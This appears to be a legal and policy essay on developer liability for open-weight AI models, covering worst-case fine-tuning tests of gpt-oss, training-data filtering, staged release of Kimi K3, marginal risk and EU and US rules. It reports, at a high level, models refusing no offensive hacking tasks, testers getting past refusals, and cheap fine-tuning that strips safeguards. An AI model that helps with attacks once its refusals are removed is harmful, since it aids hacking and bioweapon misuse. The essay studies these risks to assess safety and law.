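Some recent models have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

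A developer that wants to know what it is releasing has to test what the model can do with its refusals removed.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of open models had usually measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is of little use in predicting what the model could do after an attacker modified it. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

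OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, one of its own hosted models. The company had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability under its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably fall short of that level too.

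The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, and level with the other open models |
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
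| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, and slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, but clearly above the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | About three percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Not measured | No successes without help, the same as o3 |

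OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. The researchers found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored as well or nearly as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. They wrote that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

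The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting for it strengthens the case for release. Other limits of the study weaken that case. The training dataset was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and an attacker might have used better tools. Most of the biology tests also measured harmless stand-ins for the skills that worried OpenAI.

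OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods. One of them, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and considers that OpenAI fully carried out five of the six it marked urgent. The exception was its request for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. OpenAI had also asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

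METR also noted that OpenAI's test did not cover an attacker who misuses a version of the model that someone else has retrained. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for honest research and publish the result, which an attacker could then misuse.

A court could still learn from the test that by mid-2025 a large company could estimate what a hostile user might turn its model into. A comparable company that did not try would struggle to argue that nobody could have known. Because the thresholds are undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back after a worse result, though an injured person could demand the thresholds in a lawsuit.

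### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The cut had no clear effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

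O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got better results from a more careful experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without documents on subjects such as the engineering of dangerous viruses. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

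The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The protection largely survived 10,000 steps of training (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant biology. Safeguards added after a model's main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles also didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the best of those added safeguards.

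The 10,000 steps took the researchers only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The biology collection they used is part of a larger set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable material.

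Filtering also does not stop someone from giving the model the missing information, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The researchers add that a person with such a tool could often find the information without the model.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the models companies release. The models in the study could answer multiple-choice questions but not hold a proper conversation, and Mistral's Large 4 has about 145 times as many weights. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on tendencies, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove dangerous hacking skills without removing those that defenders need.

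An injured person could therefore argue fairly persuasively that a developer should have filtered dangerous virology out of the training data, but would have much less evidence for the same argument about hacking. The developer has to decide whether to filter before training, because filtering the data afterward means training the model again.

### Tamper resistance and staged release since then

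Researchers have also tried to build refusals into a finished model so deeply that removing them would take almost as much work as retraining it. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 independent experts, calls this work promising but says robust results have been hard to achieve. Methods meant to make a model "unlearn" something often hide the knowledge without removing it. In newer experiments, researchers confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer can leave out of the published version. So far this has worked only on a small scale.

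Staged release has achieved more, mainly by giving outsiders time to test. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

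Outside testing before release affects what a developer can later claim not to have known. After two governments have reported that a model attempts cyberattacks on request, its developer can hardly claim that this behavior was unforeseeable. Testing does not by itself prevent harm, because the developer decides what to do with the results.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Publishing a photograph of a key adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary if every shop already sells copies of the key. Marginal risk is difficult to assess because developers must decide what counts as already available.

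In their tests of Kimi K3, for example, the two institutes used a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scored how far each model got towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder, but the institutes had switched off the outside safeguards that protect the public versions.

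| What Kimi K3 is compared with | Score | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, an earlier open model | 24% | 8 points |
| Leading American hosted models without their safeguards | 76.2% | Nothing; it scores 44 points lower |
| The same hosted models as the public can use them | Not measured | Depends on how much the safeguards block |

Moonshot could fairly say that its model was far from the most capable model at hacking. It never took full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest hosted models did so in 20 on average. But a criminal cannot simply use those hosted models without their safeguards, so the comparison with GLM-5.2, or the unmeasured comparison in the last row, may be more relevant. These scores come from a single benchmark, and eight points do not correspond to any particular number of successful attacks.

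Suppose a future open model scores 76 per cent. It would add nothing over the hosted models in the table, but it would add 44 points over Kimi K3, and anyone could use that ability without a company monitoring them. Treating a hosted model's ability as something criminals already have therefore becomes more misleading as open models approach the best hosted ones.

In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of hosted models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare. It also found that open models could be much cheaper to run, a difference that test scores alone don't show. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model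 got less far.

Hosted models have also become more capable, so OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss is harder to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI could argue that the altered gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, which fell short of "High". In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that had helped to test gpt-oss, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's fixed set of biology tests. A developer whose model is only a few months behind the best hosted one cannot infer from that gap alone that its model is safe to publish.

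Small increases can also add up. If each new open model scored eight points more than the last, six more releases would take the score from 32 to 80 per cent, past the hosted average in the table. Each developer could truthfully say that its release had changed little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and urged developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. That advice seems right, because a developer that compares its model only with the latest competitor would never find a reason to stop.

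### Misuse that has already happened

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who publishes a capable image generator today can therefore foresee this crime and knows something about whom it will harm.

The evidence on cyberattacks is broader and less specific. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers combine software that security professionals designed to test their own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A week later the NCSC published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

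The November report makes it very hard for any developer to argue that criminal hacking with open models is unforeseeable, but it does not show that a particular developer's model contributed to a particular attack. Some of the attackers may have used hosted models through resellers of API access instead of open weights. The agency also said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. A developer would cite this to argue that the attack could have happened without its model. A victim would reply that making attacks faster and cheaper can lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

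### Foreseeing some misuse and foreseeing a particular harm

Every developer of a popular open model can foresee that someone will misuse it, just as every carmaker can foresee that someone will drive drunk. That knowledge alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. The evidence is much stronger if the developer knew, or would have learned from a reasonable test, that its model could substantially help a specific kind of attacker cause a specific kind of serious harm.

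Developers often describe what they tested without saying which attackers they had in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify these attackers in advance, including their skills, money, organisation and available time. A result that is reassuring about a lone beginner may not apply to a well-funded group. If a developer writes down these assumptions, a court can later check whether they were reasonable.

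Testing has a more basic limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Developers therefore learn of a specific danger from a bad result, but a good result only lowers their estimate of the risk. This should not deter developers from testing, because a court can ask what they would have found.

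The harm in Case A is the easiest of the three to foresee and prevent. Nobody altered the model, so the developer could have tested the same model the family used, including how it responds to a distressed teenager over a long conversation. Filtering the training data would probably not have helped, because encouraging self-harm is more a tendency than knowledge. But ordinary safety training could have helped, since nobody in the family tried to undo it.

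In Case B, the developer could foresee that hospitals would try the model. OpenAI, for example, reports that gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3 on a test of health conversations, and states that the model is not intended for diagnosing disease. The developer could also know, and warn, that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. It could hardly predict which illness one university's version would miss.

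In Case C, what the developer could foresee depends on what its tests found or would have found. If an altered version could do little more than solve student puzzles, the developer foresaw hacking only in a general sense. If it could break into a realistic company network unaided, the developer could foresee almost exactly what happened. The developer could not have made the refusals permanent, but it could have delayed the release, limited access or kept the model on its own servers.

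### Are the risk frameworks settled enough to be a standard of care?

Several organisations have written procedures for deciding whether to publish weights. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with normal documentation, should restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and should suspend release of a red one. Because a developer cannot withdraw published weights, the framework sets the level of ability that counts as dangerous lower for open models than for hosted ones. It also recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced person could turn it into.

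Under the framework, developers should weigh a model's abilities, likely users and conditions of use against society's capacity to cope with the harm. The framework does not give a number at which a model becomes too dangerous, and two careful companies could apply it to the same model and reach different answers. According to the framework, nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights, and experts disagree about which approaches to risk management these models need.

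Large developers also have safety policies that typically promise safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to Zhang, whether these policies work or would hold up under commercial pressure is largely untested. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models and say the field is at an early stage.

Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care in American negligence law, but it is not conclusive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply them. A court could therefore find a developer negligent even if its competitors were no more careful and had not yet agreed on a framework.

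The frameworks are probably settled enough to support a few specific expectations of a company releasing a model near the frontier. It should test altered versions of the model for the most serious harms, compare them with what is already available, and record its assumptions and results. OpenAI did most of this in 2025, and Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step. A large developer that skipped it in late 2026 would struggle to explain why. If the developer ran the tests and released the weights despite a moderately worrying result, a court would have no existing framework for judging whether that decision was reasonable.

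## What must a developer still do after the weights are public?

In many American states, manufacturers who discover that a product is dangerous after selling it must warn the people using it, and in rare cases must recall it. Statutes in Europe and several American states also require developers to document their models, assess the risks and report accidents. A developer can perform most of these duties after publishing the weights because they concern what it writes, tests and reports, but it cannot perform any that require changing or stopping a copy on someone else's computer.

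### The duty to warn

Section 10 of the Restatement on product liability makes a supplier liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable supplier would have warned. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The supplier knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property.
2. It can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
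3. It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning.

The product need not have been defective when it was sold, so the rule can cover a danger that researchers discover a year later.

McMillan Electric made motors that another company, Nutech, built into home ventilators. About ten other fires had occurred before one of these ventilators set fire to a house in Minnesota in 2012, and McMillan knew of the problem. The Minnesota Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018) that McMillan had no duty to warn homeowners. McMillan met the first and fourth conditions but not the second and third, because Nutech was its only customer and McMillan had no records of who owned the ventilators.

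Textron, which makes golf cars, had a weaker defence in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of one of its cars at a racetrack. Textron knew which dealer had bought the car, because that dealer used to ask it for replacement stickers. After an earlier death, a lawyer for the victim's family had also asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. The judge let Jenks's wife present the claim at trial.

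A developer that publishes weights will usually meet the first condition once users or researchers report a serious fault. It will often meet the fourth too, since posting a notice takes almost no effort. The other two conditions depend on how it distributes the model.

If anyone can download the weights anonymously, the developer is in much the same position as McMillan. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier does not need individual names if its records show what kinds of people use the product, but the duty may not arise if there are no records at all.

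Some developers ask for a name and an email address before letting anyone download the weights. They can then write to everyone on that list, as Textron could have written to its dealer. The list will not include people who got the weights from someone else, or customers of an app that a registered user built.

The developer can post a warning on the model's download page. It would reach new users and anyone who comes back, but not the parent in Case A, who installed the model months ago and never returned. Someone injured through a new user's copy may not need section 10. If the developer leaves the page unchanged after learning of a danger, it supplies each later copy knowing about the fault, so the ordinary duty to warn at the time of supply should apply.

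Section 10 gives developers a reason not to find out who their users are. The Minnesota Supreme Court worried about a similar incentive when it abandoned a test that counted a manufacturer's voluntary warnings as a reason to impose the duty. The court's concern was that the test might discourage manufacturers from warning anyone. A court could weaken Section 10's incentive by asking whether a careful developer would have collected users' contact details before publishing the model, given how dangerous it was.

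Not every state recognizes a duty to warn after sale. Bexis (2024), who writes a blog for lawyers defending manufacturers, cites decisions rejecting it under the law of Illinois, Mississippi and Oklahoma. Section 10 also applies only to businesses that distribute products, so an injured person would again have to show that weights are a product and that the release was commercial. A public consortium might face a negligence claim instead. Under section 39 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, people who create a continuing risk, even blamelessly, must take reasonable care to reduce it.

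The duty fits Case B best. A university that registered for the download is easy to reach, unlikely to know about a newly discovered fault, and able to stop using the model. In Case C, warning the criminal would be pointless and might advertise the model's abilities. The developer could tell security agencies or software makers what it had learned, but section 10 probably does not require this, because the potential victims include almost every company with a computer network.

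### The much narrower duty to recall

Under section 11 of the same Restatement, a supplier must recall a product only if the government orders it to under a statute or regulation, but a supplier that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. Bexis lists decisions in which courts applying the law of dozens of states refused to impose a broader duty to recall. The Restatement's reasoning is that manufacturers would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older models, and that government agencies are better than juries at judging whether a recall is worthwhile.

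In Adams v. Genie Industries (2010), New York's highest court saw no reason to create a duty to recall a lift when the injured person was merely repeating the reasons the manufacturer should not have sold it. This reasoning applies well to weights, because someone who says a developer should have recalled dangerous weights will often mean that it should not have released them in the first place.

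California is less protective of manufacturers. Justia's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence*, a jury instruction with notes on past cases, covers careless failure to recall or repair a product. In one of these cases, a manufacturer had told owners that its equipment was unsafe and offered to fix it for $500. The court still thought a jury could find the manufacturer negligent for not fixing it.

The two OpenAI models that Casper and colleagues compare would raise different legal questions. If OpenAI had left the faulty GPT-4o update running, an injured user could have brought a claim without a rule requiring recall, because OpenAI would have kept supplying answers from a model it knew to be faulty. If gpt-oss-120b had become known for the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped supplying it, but an injured person who already had a copy would have had to base a claim on a failure to warn or on mistakes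 made before release.

A developer that announces a recall takes on work it might otherwise have avoided. It should probably explain the danger publicly and ask other websites to remove their copies. Quietly replacing the file would give existing users no reason to stop using the old version.

### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The EU AI Act imposes duties directly on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The provider is usually the developer that first makes a model available in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding and do not apply to liability law.

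As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video from text. Uploading the weights to a public website counts as placing the model on the market, and the developer is still the provider even if someone else runs the website.

A provider normally has five duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
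- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the Union, if it is based elsewhere

The open-source exemption removes the first two requirements and the last. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

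To qualify for the exemption, the developer must also publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture, and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations. The public therefore gets much of the information the developer would otherwise have given its business customers.

The licence must let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. MIT and Apache 2.0 clearly qualify. The Llama 3.2 licence probably does not, because the European Commission says that restrictions triggered by a large number of users disqualify a licence. The Commission does accept specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A developer might therefore ban dangerous uses and keep this exemption, but the same ban could disqualify it from the open-source exclusion in the new product liability directive.

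The two laws also treat paid services differently. A company such as Z.AI, which publishes weights and sells optional access to the same models, can probably still claim the AI Act's exemption, because the Commission does not count optional paid services as charging for the model. Under the product liability directive, the paid service may make the free release commercial, so the company could be liable for a defect even if the AI Act excuses it from some paperwork.

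### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could affect the whole Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of training computation suggests, but the European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless.

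The exemption exists mainly because open models are already transparent. That justifies less paperwork, but knowing how a model works does not stop anyone from using it to design a weapon. Developers of these models must therefore provide the full documentation, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence.

The duty to assess and reduce risks lasts for the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission takes to include its use after release. A developer can keep assessing published weights, for instance by running new tests when researchers find a better way to remove refusals. Reducing the risk is much harder once the weights are public, so most of the effective measures have to come before publication. Developers that sign the code of practice commit to protecting a model's weights only until they publish or securely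 delete them.

A developer can keep reporting incidents after release, but only those it hears about. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes harm difficult to trace. The developer may learn of an incident only through journalists, researchers or the police.

A serious incident is broadly defined as an event that a model leads to "directly or indirectly" and that results in death or serious harm to health or property. If a developer whose model has systemic risk learns what happened, it would probably have to report the teenager's injury in Case A and the attack in Case C. It might also have to report the patient's harm in Case B, depending on whether the university's version still counts as the developer's model. Reporting an incident does not amount to admitting fault.

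### When someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider

The university in Case B almost certainly does not become a provider of a general-purpose model by fine-tuning one. The European Commission expects a modifier to become a provider only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 10²⁵, which is itself an enormous training run.

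Anyone who passes the threshold has duties only for what they changed, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, they take on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Most of the techniques studied, which were not limited to fine-tuning, improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Removing a model's refusals also takes little computing power. The criminal in Case C would therefore stay far below the threshold, as would someone who publishes a version without safeguards.

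The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer can be expected to consider smaller ones, such as the removal of refusals, when it assesses its model. The AI Act thus places much of the responsibility for small-scale fine-tuning on the original developer, but only the responsibility to plan for it in advance.

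Williams and colleagues also expect that regulators will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modifications. One example they give is restricting which modifications people can make, but this is practical only for a developer that hosts its model, not for one that publishes the weights. If modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, Williams and colleagues would consider regulating them directly. Direct regulation seems sensible for a company that publishes a dangerous version under its own name, but it would do little about anonymous criminals.

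### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can demand information, test a model and require a developer to reduce its risks. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, but they need not retrain them where that is impossible.

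The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model from the market. With open weights, the developer could only take down its page and ask other sites to do the same.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). None of the eight main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) removes the duties on general-purpose models. The package postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, and those in regulated products such as medical devices now have until August 2028 to comply. It therefore gives hospitals and companies that build on open weights more time than the developers of those weights.

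The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems provided by the company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in its group. If an unrelated start-up builds an app on published weights, the AI Office supervises the model's developer, while national authorities will normally supervise the start-up. An official investigating a harmful app may therefore have to work with another authority to find out whether the fault was already in the weights.

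### Does the nudification ban reach open image models?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps built for this purpose and, according to Orrick, systems that lack reasonable and effective safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

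The developer of an open image model has one good argument that the ban does not apply to it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes wording that refers to placing an "AI system" on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Act distinguishes systems from models, and a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights can therefore argue that whoever builds the image generator supplies the system.

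The law firm Paul Weiss reads the ban as extending to providers of general-purpose generative AI that lack reasonable safeguards. That reading is convincing for a company that runs its own image generator, but less so for one that releases only weights. Many developers also publish software that lets people use the model immediately, however, and a court might well treat the weights and software together as a system. An open licence would not exempt the developer, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and it could clarify how the ban applies to released weights.

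If the ban applies, developers of open models will struggle to comply. Criminals already use modified open models for nudification, so the misuse is foreseeable. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but people who download a model can remove both. Paul Weiss also recommends filtering the training data. The effects of filtering would remain after download, although someone could fine-tune the model on the missing images.

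### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, will apply in full from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws and provide updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the law largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards".

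A steward is an organisation, such as a non-profit foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. Since September 2026, it must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it helps develop the software. Authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. These duties all concern the steward's own work, so it can perform them without controlling anyone's copy of the software.

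The consortium that published the Swiss model might count as a steward, while a company that publishes weights to promote its paid service looks more like a manufacturer. It is uncertain whether the law covers weights, because it defines software as computer code, but it clearly covers ordinary software published with them, such as the program that runs the model. A duty to provide security updates would go further than EU product liability law, which can make a manufacturer liable for a missing update but does not require it to supply one.

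### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most open-weight models probably used less. When a covered developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments in the report, and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

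These duties apply whether or not the weights are open. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, as an open-weight release does. The developer can write its framework and report without knowing who will download the model.

Other parts of SB 53 are written for models the developer still controls. The framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased" weights, so this duty ends for a model once its weights are public. Large developers must also send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, but these summaries provide little information about copies used elsewhere.

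Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A developer that publishes its weights under the MIT licence authorises every modification, so this category would hardly ever apply. It might apply under Meta's licence if someone removed the model's safety measures. As in European product liability law, the choice of licence could change the developer's duties even though it does not change what users are able to do.

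SB 53 is aimed at disasters, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer would not normally have to report any of the three example cases. It could therefore fully comply with SB 53 and still face a negligence claim from the teenager in Case A.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer without logs may learn little about an incident in that time.

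Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework when it decided to publish weights. The check is no harder after publication, because the evidence is in the company's own records.

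### Adjusting duties to lost control

Legislators have sometimes proposed a duty that open-source developers could not perform and then narrowed it. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill on the most powerful models, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the bill's first version, this covered all copies and derivatives of a model, which worried people who published weights. Legislators later limited it to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

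The narrower clause would have excused a developer from shutting down copies it could not reach, but not from its other duties. The developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm caused by many modified versions of its model. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large enough fine-tuning run would have become responsible for the result as a developer.

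California's Digital Age Assurance Act (2025) posed a similar problem for ordinary software. It requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Slater points out that Apple and Microsoft can do this, but some volunteer-made versions of Linux do not have central accounts. Legislators revised the rules in 2026 to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

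Slater argues that a developer's obligations should match its actual knowledge and control. SB 1047's amended clause follows that principle more closely than the age rules do. A company could publish an operating system under an open licence and still run the accounts of millions of users, whose ages it could easily ask. An exemption based on the licence is simpler to apply, but it can excuse companies that kept control. For AI models, a better rule would excuse a developer only from acting on copies it cannot reach, and would preserve its duties for its own records, download page and hosted versions.

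| Duty | What triggers it | Can the developer perform it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users (section 10, in many US states) | Learning of a substantial risk to people it can identify and reach | Partly, through its page and any list of registered users |
| Recall the product (section 11) | A government order, or starting a voluntary recall | Only from its own page, though it can ask others to remove copies |
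| Keep documentation and inform companies that build on the model (AI Act) | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary (AI Act) | Placing any general-purpose model on the EU market | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (AI Act) | Training above 10²⁵ calculations, or a Commission decision | It can keep assessing them, but must do most of the reducing before release |
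| Report serious incidents (AI Act) | Learning of an incident involving a model with systemic risk | Yes, if it hears of the incident |
| Prevent non-consensual intimate images (AI Act) | Supplying an AI system; unclear for weights alone | Mostly no, because users can remove safeguards |
| Keep a security policy and report exploited flaws (Cyber Resilience Act) | Acting as steward of open-source software for commercial use | Yes |
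| Publish a safety framework (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | Being a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Report critical incidents (SB 53, RAISE) | Discovering a qualifying incident | Yes, if it hears of the incident |
| Undergo independent audits (SB 315) | Being a large frontier developer, from 2028 | Yes |
| Protect unreleased weights (SB 53) | Being a large frontier developer | No longer applies to published weights |
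| Shut the model down (SB 1047, vetoed) | Training a covered model | Only for copies it controls |

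## Should losing control reduce the developer's duty, or should foreseeing the harm extend it?

California's legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in SB 1047 because a developer cannot switch off copies it does not hold. One could argue more broadly from the same fact that a developer should not be responsible for anything people do with a model it no longer controls. But one could also argue that if a developer expects people to misuse its model, it should be responsible for that misuse, whoever holds the weights.

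Tort law gives some weight to both control and foreseeability. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), liability for AI currently depends on how much control the user has over the output and how well the developer can foresee uses and harms. If either is clear, courts can generally work out who is responsible. With open weights, both may be clear but suggest that different people are responsible. In Case C, the criminal has complete control of the copy, and the developer may well have foreseen the attack.

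### The argument from control

In its simplest form, the argument from control runs as follows:

1. People answer only for harm they can prevent.
2. After release, a developer cannot prevent harm that people do with their own copies.
3. The developer therefore does not answer for harm done after release.

The first premise is attractive because few people would blame someone who cannot swim for failing to rescue a drowning stranger. But the best-known defenders of open weights mostly do not draw the conclusion.

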